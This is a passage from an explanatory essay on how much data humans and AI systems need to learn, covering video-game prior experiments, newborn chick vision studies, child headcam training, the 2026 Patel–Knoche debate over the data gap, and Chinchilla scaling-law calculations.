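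If a network with an installed prior reached a five-year-old's command of English from as many words as a five-year-old has heard, this would show that the prior was sufficient, but not that children have it. Very different priors can lead to the same result, as the brackets and the cellular automata did. Researchers who install a prior also know what the network will have to learn. McCoy and Griffiths could choose parts that suited their test languages, whereas evolution does not work toward a known target.

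These networks also receive their prior in a way children could not, as a complete set of starting parameters, which is far too large to fit in a genome. The program that generates the practice patterns is short enough to fit, and a developing brain might in principle produce similar patterns, but the experiments give no evidence that it does.

A child could also acquire the prior after birth. Infants spend about a year watching objects move and people act before they say much. If patterns on a grid can prepare a network for English, watching the world might prepare a child for it too. The preference for grouping words into phrases would then be learned, though not from language. Researchers can't distinguish this from inheritance by training a network on text. They need learners whose experience they can control from birth.

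## Experiments on newborn chicks, infants and video-game players

Researchers can't erase what an adult knows, but they can set a task in which most of it is useless. If people then learn much more slowly, their usual speed depended heavily on that knowledge. Video games suit this method because a designer can change how everything on the screen looks without changing the game itself.

### Taking the clues out of a game

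Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature. They told players only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. A different group of 120 people played each version of the game, and all versions had the same layout, goal and shortest route.

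| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 | – |
| Screen turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 | – |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, enemies and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
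| Dangerous things look attractive, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped. Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door, compared with 42 of the 120 who saw plain blocks. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were. A plain block still stands out from the background, so a player can guess that it is worth reaching, but that guess is useless when there are decoys.

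The last version was so frustrating that many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. People who quit probably found the game harder than those who finished, so the average of 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder for anyone to see, Dubey and colleagues tested an AI agent, a program that learns which actions to take by trial and error. The full game was too hard for any agent they had, so they used a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The agent took nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image and so treats similar patches alike. The averages included only runs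 in which the agent eventually succeeded.

People needed about 3,000 key inputs for the smaller game in its original form and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so its disadvantage fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

The hardest version of the full game took people 20 minutes, or about 65,000 inputs at the same rate of about 3,250 a minute. Hiding the visual clues made them 11 times slower, but they still needed about 60 times fewer inputs than the agent needed for a simpler game. Better learning might explain the remaining gap, but the players also had other priors to rely on. They knew that things fall, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they struggled to finish themselves after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

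Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people immediately went to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that expects objects and goals

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach and gives a program, EMPA, some of the concepts that people bring to a game. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, that each kind moves in its own way, and that objects can push, destroy or pick up one another when they touch. It uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best explain what has happened so far. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It plans by simulating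 the game under the rules it has inferred so far.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and more efficient than people on roughly two thirds of the 90. Double DQN, a standard neural-network agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game *Zelda*, for instance, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps, while Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

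EMPA has little left to learn about each new game. With ten kinds of objects, its language of rules can describe over 3.6 × 10^37 games. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take log₂(3.6 × 10^37), or about 125 bits of information. A network that starts from pixels and random parameters also has to learn that the game contains objects.

This comparison favours EMPA in two ways. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it never has to separate one object from another. The games are also all written in the rule language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the correct rules are always among its options. McCoy and Griffiths's network had a similar advantage, because their artificial languages were built from the same parts as its training data. EMPA shows how much a well-matched prior can reduce the experience needed to learn a game, but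 it doesn't show where people's priors come from.

Tsividis and colleagues attribute the human prior to "evolution, development and culture", and experiments on adults can't separate the three. Players must have learned about keys and ladders, which are too recent for people to have evolved specific knowledge of them. The expectation that the world contains objects is more likely to be inherited. Dubey and colleagues note that infants perceive objects as connected wholes by two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. The priors that appear earlier in infancy also tended to help the players more.

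An ability that appears at two months could still be learned. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* showed with brain scans that two-month-olds represent pictures from the same category more similarly than pictures from different categories. But an infant who is awake half the time has had about 700 hours of visual experience by that age.

### Chicks that have seen one object

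Chicks allow a much cleaner test because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the start. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it, so researchers can learn what a chick recognizes by watching where it goes.

Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white box with screens on two walls. For a week, the screens showed only one virtual object, which rocked through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed this object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. The chicks recognized their own object from the new angles, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did. Wood concluded that newborn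 brains come equipped to recognize objects.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether a network could learn this from the same surroundings. They recreated the box in a video-game engine, moved a camera through it as a chick might move its head, and trained transformers on 80,000 of the resulting images. The networks started with random parameters and received no labels. Each network turned an image into a list of numbers, and training made these lists more alike for images taken within 300 milliseconds of each other and less alike for other images. Images taken that close together almost always show the same thing, so the network learns features that stay the same when the viewing angle changes.

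The trained transformers all did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. Convolutional networks did better still. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared convolutional networks of different sizes before and after training, on a test where guessing scores 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
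|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on the order of views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, trained on altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, trained in the same way as the 10-layer network | 76.1% | about 80% |

The 34-layer network scored 76% before training because its design already suits images. Such a design is compact enough to fit in a small genome. However, the smaller networks gained more from training and reached similar scores, so a strong inheritance was helpful but not necessary.

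These results led Wood, in the 2024 paper with Pandey and colleagues, to withdraw the claim that the chicks' behaviour requires innate object recognition. The group now argues that chicks inherit a general way of learning from sequences of views. Most of the networks that learned from such sequences had trouble with the same angles as the chicks.

Other experiments support the view that chicks learn to recognize objects. Pandey and colleagues cite work in which chicks formed distorted or less general representations when the object they saw moved too fast or too jerkily. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* found that chicks recognized objects with surfaces but failed on line drawings of the same objects.

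### Did the networks need more data?

At ten images a second, the networks' 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of waking vision. A chick that is awake half the time would take in about 3 million images in its first week at that rate, far more than the networks had. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Whether they learned from less data than the chicks therefore depends on whether repeats count, and nobody knows how often a chick's brain replays what it has seen.

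The main test also gave the networks an advantage over the chicks. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. When the classifier was also trained on only one range, convolutional networks scored lower, though still well above chance.

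Pandey and colleagues then removed the labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object and tested whether it made larger errors on the unfamiliar one, as it should if the network could tell them apart. The errors were larger with the convolutional network and three of the four transformers. This shows that these networks can solve the task without labels, but a reliable difference in error is a weaker result than a chick's consistent choices.

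In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding comparison. They gave 312 artificial agents virtual bodies in copies of the chicks' boxes and let each learn for a million steps. The agents had to choose where to go, and they learned without labels or outside rewards.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent near the familiar object instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
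| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognized their object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Many of the agents that failed to recognize the object from new angles preferred the unfamiliar object, because it looked more like the original view. This doesn't show that their vision was the main problem, because they may have lacked a suitable drive, the kind of inheritance that Marblestone thinks matters most. Pak and colleagues rewarded the agents for finding anything new, whereas a chick is drawn to one familiar thing. But the agents' visual networks also had only two layers. An agent with a better visual network and a reward for staying close to its first object would show which mattered more.

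### Built-in structure and varied experience

In a different experiment, Wood found that chicks raised with a single object learned to rely on its shape as well as its colour. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether networks would do the same. Before training, transformers grouped new objects by colour. After training on simulated views of a single object from the chick's box, all but the smallest grouped new objects by shape.

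The researchers then restricted the simulated experience. Transformers largely failed to learn shape when the camera couldn't turn, jumped between positions, or moved along only one direction. Convolutional networks learned shape in nearly all of these conditions. Both kinds of network failed when the images came in random order. The convolutional design, a prior about how images are organized, therefore reduced the variety of experience needed. This is one of the clearest cases of a simple built-in structure replacing data, although the paper doesn't estimate how many images this saves.

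An inherited feature of the eye can also act as a prior, affecting what the brain learns even though it contains no information about any particular shape. The transformers had learned shape with the help of artificial changes to their images, such as turning some grey. Without such changes, transformers trained on video from adults' head-mounted cameras kept sorting objects by colour. Pandey and colleagues replaced the artificial changes with a filter modelled on the human retina, which sees colour best in a small central area. The larger transformers then learned shape, but failed when a simple version of the filter had too large a colour area. Because the filter copied a human eye, this doesn't show that a chick's eye has the same effect.

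### An expectation that evidence did not change

Tests of object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists, gave a different result. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks with a virtual object that never went behind anything. After four days, they made the object disappear behind one of two screens. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder test, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still searched in the right place.

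In a second experiment, four chicks lived in a normal virtual world and four lived in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. Both worlds were equally predictable, so a learner that only fitted its experience should have learned to wait at the other screen in the second world. After thousands of these events, all four chicks in that world still waited at the screen where the object had disappeared.

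The groups were small, but each bird's preference was statistically clear. A chick might pass this second test by waiting where it last saw the object. The moving screens in the first experiment make that explanation less convincing, though the birds in that experiment had never seen an object teleport. Experience has some influence, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop poorer object permanence, but thousands of hidden jumps did not teach the chicks in the second experiment a new rule.

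An animal can hatch with an expectation that its genome doesn't encode directly. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of electrical activity cross its retinas as connected patches that follow continuous paths, much as objects do. Neurons also tend to strengthen connections between cells that fire in quick succession. In simulations cited by Wood and colleagues, the waves and this learning rule together gave networks useful priors for vision. The genome would then need to specify only the learning rule and a way to generate the waves, and both could be very compact.

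This resembles training language models on cellular automata before any text, except that embryos produce these patterns naturally. It would make object permanence both learned and inherited. Wood and colleagues suggest that learning may then slow or stop after a critical period, which could explain why later evidence had so little effect. Nobody has shown that the waves cause object permanence in chicks, and zebrafish can develop at least one working visual circuit without any neural activity.

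### Seeing through a child's eyes

Researchers can't raise children in such boxes, but some children have worn cameras. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) used about 500 hours of video from three children, recorded for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The largest share, 221 hours, came from a child known as S. If S was awake for 11 hours a day, the video covers about 2.5% of S's waking time in that period.

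Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained transformers with no built-in knowledge of objects to predict the contents of such video. Models trained on the children's video did much better on visual tests than an untrained one, and results differed fairly little depending on which child's video was used. The models trained on S's video also developed broad categories without any labelled examples. When later given labels, they were much better than an untrained model at marking where things of a given kind appeared in a picture.

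The models were weaker at separating objects from their surroundings. Their representations depended less on the object, and more on the background and simple surface features, than those of other models. Infants seem to have a basic notion of connected, bounded objects by two months, so children might inherit this ability. But the models saw only a small fraction of one child's life and couldn't touch anything or choose where to look, so their failure is weak evidence that the ability is innate. The categories they did learn are good evidence that a child could learn those too.

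Choosing where to look may matter a great deal for learning. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* tracked toddlers' eyes during play and trained networks on only the part of each image that the child was looking at. Video from one 12-minute session was enough for a network to learn to recognize individual objects from different angles. Networks trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse. Toddlers look at a toy for longer while they hold and turn it, which gives them a series of linked views. If people inherit a tendency to play like this, it improves the data they learn from without containing any knowledge of the objects.

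### Two hours of Atari

An agent without human knowledge can now learn many games about as quickly as people do. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. At each step, it simulates the consequences of a sample of possible actions and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. As it improves, it also goes back over old experience and works out what it should have learned.

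The usual test gives an agent 100,000 steps of four frames each, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human score is 1. According to the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, so it beat the human score in at least half of the games, and by a wide margin in some. Byrnes's objection to ignoring replay applies here too, because the program gets far more than two hours of practice from that play.

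Its results were very uneven, however, and it did badly in some games where rewards are rare and come only after a long series of correct actions. In a game that gives points often, a program can start with random actions and gradually repeat those that work. But if the player must find a key and take it to a door before getting any reward, random actions may never produce one, and the program has nothing to learn from. Planning doesn't solve this, because a program can't plan towards a reward it has never encountered.

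The human prior seems most valuable in games that rarely reward a beginner. Dubey and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of their game, and hiding the objects left players with little idea where to go. When Tsividis and colleagues made EMPA explore at random, it failed badly in games that required a sequence of steps, although it still had its concepts of objects and rules. A prior can therefore save an enormous amount of data by guiding what a learner tries, but it saves much less when the game provides frequent feedback. No single ratio can describe how much faster an inherited prior makes people learn, because the speedup depends on how often the task rewards a beginner.

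EfficientZero V2 doesn't start from nothing either. Its designers chose its network, planning method and learning rules, and could draw on years of research comparing earlier agents on Atari games. Like the winning setting in the toy example, those choices take little space to write down, but finding them required a long search.

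## The 2026 dispute over the data gap

A language model, like a game-playing agent, owes its design to years of research. It is then pretrained on trillions of tokens before it works for users. People who compare this history with a human life disagree about which part of it corresponds to evolution. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the amount of data it needs is less surprising, since evolution was slow and wasteful too, and the fair test of a model is how fast it learns after pretraining. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, researchers still have to explain why the model needs tens of thousands of times as much language as a child.

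### Which stage of training resembles evolution

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, treats all of training as evolution. Gradient descent slowly packs a vast amount of experience into a model's parameters, as selection packed our ancestors' experience into DNA. When training ends, the parameters stop changing and the model adapts to its input through in-context learning, a stage that corresponds to a human life. Buckman adds that, under some assumptions, natural selection moves a trait's average in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent takes the same kind of step but calculates the direction instead of finding it through births and deaths.

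*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* made the same comparison before its author withdrew most of it. On this view, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a president in the way a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven. The comparison fails here because nobody inherits the names of presidents. Buckman concedes that models may hold more in their parameters than DNA can, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome.

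Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* instead compares evolution to AI researchers' search for good designs and settings. Evolution was only the outer loop around each animal's own learning, which died with the animal. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. AI companies run gradient descent on one large model, which is more like a single very long life. Byrnes similarly compares the genome to the code of a learning program.

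Pope thought this search was small, and doubted that OpenAI had used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. That may no longer be true, since Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

Pope also points to culture, a non-genetic inheritance through which people pass on part of what they learn. He calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figure is very rough because the calculation treats all updates as equally useful. Culture can explain why a child today learns arithmetic that no ancestor knew. But it explains the data gap poorly, because language models receive the same inheritance in their training text and still need far more text than people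 do.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for further learning. When Patel brought up the size of the genome, Karpathy agreed that evolution must have passed on a method of learning. He said that in pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops internal machinery for recognizing and continuing patterns, including the machinery for in-context learning, and that only this machinery resembles what evolution gave people. He suspects that the facts may even hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory.

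Karpathy's distinction is the most useful of these comparisons because it allows pretraining to resemble evolution in one respect and education in another. It also suggests that the part resembling evolution may not need most of the data. Charpentier and colleagues cite an estimate that the mechanism for in-context learning first appears after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what leading models are trained on. But nobody has measured how much text it takes to make the mechanism as good as it is in the best models.

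Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also rejects a one-to-one match. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. A model starts with random parameters, while a brain starts with regions already connected to the senses and muscles. He called the difference in data a real puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter in practice.

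Amodei mentioned contexts of a million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would take 500 hours to hear or read that much, about a month of waking life. The 200 million tokens of a childhood would fill 200 such contexts. A million-token context is therefore still far too short to stand for a human life, which Buckman's comparison requires it to do.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, rejects pretraining as a starting point. In his view, a prior is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and a model that learns to write what people would write gets no feedback about either. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that infants wave their hands and move their eyes and see what happens, without anyone showing them the correct movement. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that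 hunting a seal in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thought understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, doesn't think pretraining has any human counterpart. He told Patel that evolution probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, but people learn them well too, so he concluded that people might have "better machine learning, period".

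His comparison of old and new skills is a good way to separate inherited knowledge of a subject from a general ability to learn, but it doesn't separate evolution from lifetime learning, because people could inherit the general ability too. An inherited prior also doesn't have to be about the subject being learned. A beginner at programming may benefit from much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and planning a series of actions.

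### Patel and Knoche

These comparisons led to a direct dispute in 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argued that AI had made little clear progress in sample efficiency and had improved mainly through more and better data. Samuel Knoche, whose LessWrong essay corrected LeCun's estimate of how much data the eyes deliver, argued that most of the data gap between humans and AI comes from unfair comparisons.

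Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by producing training data for narrow skills. Specialists convert old documents into polished Word files, or write realistic reviews of company mergers, so that models can learn from them. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

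Patel also cites Epoch AI's finding that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can obtain data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its hidden settings or design that way, so he infers that data is the main source of progress. This is weak evidence, since methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change employers. He concludes that people learn on a different scaling curve from models, but he doesn't identify the method that accounts for the difference.

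Knoche attributes the gap to several causes. The best-known comparisons are between a person with years of experience and a network with random parameters. He argues that a teenager who spends 30 hours learning to drive is adapting to driving after almost two decades of other training. A child also learns words together with sights, sounds and touch, while a text model has to learn what a word means from other words. And companies have had little reason to use less text, because collecting more was usually cheaper than getting models to learn more from each page.

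Knoche gives two examples of what they could have done. Training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added its output to the training data. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. He also expects gains from programs that learn a model of the world and practise inside it, and from inherited drives such as curiosity. Most of these methods save data by using more computation on each example.

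In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern considers whether children need less data because they choose what to learn. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but he finds children's actual choices unremarkable and far from what an ideal explorer would pick.

Byrnes replied to Knoche that driving shows a real gap even after allowing for life experience. He imagined giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If any existing program could learn to drive this way, he argued, someone would have done it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

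Knoche conceded that a few ideas were still missing, especially for building a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. But he gave a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours. That is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of driving, but less than a fifth of the roughly 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. So whether his program would match human sample efficiency depends on whether the years before driving lessons count as training data. The two men agree that current programs lack something, but disagree about how much it differs from existing methods.

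### Learning one more skill

Patel has an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone counts those years. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for the evolution and childhood that a model never had, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as quickly as an educated adult. But Patel writes that, unlike an educated person, a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language.

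If Patel is right, pretraining does not give a model everything that evolution and childhood give a person. His argument counts against inherited knowledge, but not against an inherited way of learning. Evolution may have produced a better learner than pretraining does, in which case the educated adult still benefits from it. Patel himself credits evolution with finding good settings and loss functions.

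The size of this remaining gap is uncertain. The 100 professors are an illustration, and when a LessWrong reader asked whether any research supported the claim, the essay cited none. The number of experts a company hires also depends on how reliable its product has to be. A novice programmer can ask a colleague for help, while a commercial model has to handle requests from millions of customers. Companies may therefore buy much more data than a model would need to reach a beginner's level.

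Some of the inefficiency comes from poor feedback. Sutskever told Patel that, in the usual method, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade for its final answer. A grade of pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. A teacher who points out the one faulty step among 1,000 conveys about ten bits, and usually explains the mistake as well. Comparing a model with a person by number of attempts therefore makes the model look like a worse learner than it is, because the person received better feedback on each attempt.

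People can also judge their own progress without a teacher. Sutskever noted that a teenage driver can immediately tell how badly they are driving. A value function, which predicts the eventual result from the current situation, could let a model do the same. He suspected that evolution had built something like this into human emotions, and recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks.

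In-context learning is the main evidence against Patel's claim. Knoche points out that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that models learn a new human language in context from less data than people need, but cited no test.

In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel suggested why the two kinds of learning might differ. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.07 bits of parameter storage per token. When it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

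This ratio measures storage rather than learning, since the model uses as much space for a comma as for an important fact. But it shows why nobody gives a model a lifetime of experience in one context. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, and the 200 million tokens of a childhood would take up 64 terabytes.

Patel asked Amodei why companies build so many training exercises for ordinary office software if models already learn so well in context. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalize from the exercises, not to teach them every skill separately. GPT-1, an early language model, trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text and generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad range of web pages. When given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. Amodei expects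 reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way once the exercises are varied enough.

If so, each new skill should need less specialized data than the last. The rapid growth of the data industry that Patel describes is some evidence against this, although companies may be buying more data because they are attempting harder jobs.

In-context learning is a good answer to Patel for tasks that fit into one conversation, but a much weaker one for jobs in which knowledge builds up over months. Sutton told Patel that no one could teach a worker everything in advance, because each client and company is different. He said a continually learning program would store what it learned about them in its parameters. But training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". Until someone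 cures it in a leading model, people keep a large advantage in lasting learning, even if their advantage in quick learning is small or absent.

### How much data would an infinite model save?

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has more synapses than any model has parameters. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters, a factor of 20. Knoche compares 150 trillion with a rumoured 10 trillion, a factor of 15. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain's greater size might explain part of the data gap.

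A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, makes it possible to calculate how much. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the unrounded values from the original paper's source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

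The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data so as to make the loss as small as possible. Increasing N by 1% and cutting D by 1% lowers the parameter term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. At the best division the two changes cancel:

α × (parameter term) = β × (data term)

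The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. In an infinitely large model the parameter term disappears. The amount of data can then shrink until the data term alone is as large as the two terms were together. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data shrinks by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the commonly quoted exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. The unrounded exponents also give 8.5. Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore slightly high, which favors the other side.

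Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fit was faulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the problems to the optimizer used for the fit and the rounding of the results. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 for parameters and 0.3658 for data, reduce the saving to 7.1. The correction also raised B from 410.7 to about 2,085, but this doesn't change the saving because B cancels out.

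The figure of 8.5 applies only to a model that was compute-optimal to begin with. Companies often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a small model costs less to run. In such a model the parameter term makes up more of the loss, so enlarging the model saves more data. The table gives the saving for several cases, including a model with the size and training data of Llama 3.

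| Original model | Replacement | Saving in data, original fit | Saving in data, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times as large | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Compute-optimal | Infinitely large | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Infinitely large | 15-fold | 33-fold |

Making a compute-optimal model as large as the brain would therefore cut the data it needs by a factor of four to five, and no increase in size would cut it by a factor of ten. Even the 33-fold saving is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times. Under the original formula, an infinitely large model trained on a person's 200 million tokens would only match a compute-optimal model trained on 1.7 billion.

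Size may matter more for self-driving cars. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and Knoche's count of synapses is over 4,000 times higher. According to the formula, extra data can make up for only a limited shortage of parameters. Shrinking a compute-optimal model more than tenfold (sevenfold with the corrected fit) makes its parameter term alone larger than the original model's extra loss, so no amount of data can restore its performance. Nobody has shown that driving follows the same formula as text. If it does, part of the enormous amount of driving data makes up for a small computer, as Knoche argues, and is weak evidence of how efficiently a larger network could learn.

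### Whether the formula reaches that far

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The calculation extends it to a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 6,000 times as many as the largest of these, and to 200 million tokens, one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of data. Compute-optimal models get about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas a person hears or reads about two words per million synapses, a ratio ten million times lower.

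Even within the original range, the data do not determine the formula precisely. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from a grid of 4,500 guesses for the five constants, adjusts each guess to reduce the error and keeps the best result. It uses many starting points because a search from a single point can get stuck on a poor answer. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated B at 2,085 from 240 training runs, with a standard error of about 1,300. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the law's advice on dividing computation between model size and data is robust, but that advice concerns models near the optimum, not infinitely large ones.

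Patel's argument also relies on the formula adding its two terms, which assumes that extra parameters help equally whether data is plentiful or scarce. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law in which parameters and data interact. When fitted to a limited selection of training runs, this law had an error of 1.57 on the most distant predictions, compared with 9.82 for the Chinchilla form. When both were fitted to the full set, their errors at that distance were similar, at 2.32 and 2.46. Patel correctly wrote that different constants would not change the nature of his result, but a different functional form might.

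In an online discussion of his essay, Gwern called any extrapolation from Chinchilla a loose lower bound on what networks could achieve with other training methods. He noted that researchers had already improved sample efficiency about tenfold with heavier weight decay, repeated data and averaged models. He thinks the brain may be a hugely oversized network trained in a way nobody has tried at that scale.

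The experiments by Kim and colleagues are the closest test, because they used 200 million tokens, the amount Patel assigns to a childhood. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger model can never do worse, but theirs eventually did until the researchers strengthened weight decay. The formula therefore fails at this scale, and how much a larger model helps depends on the training method. The researchers estimated that even unlimited size would reduce the data needed only 5.17-fold, whereas an explanation based on size would need a thousandfold reduction. However, their actual models were far smaller than a brain.

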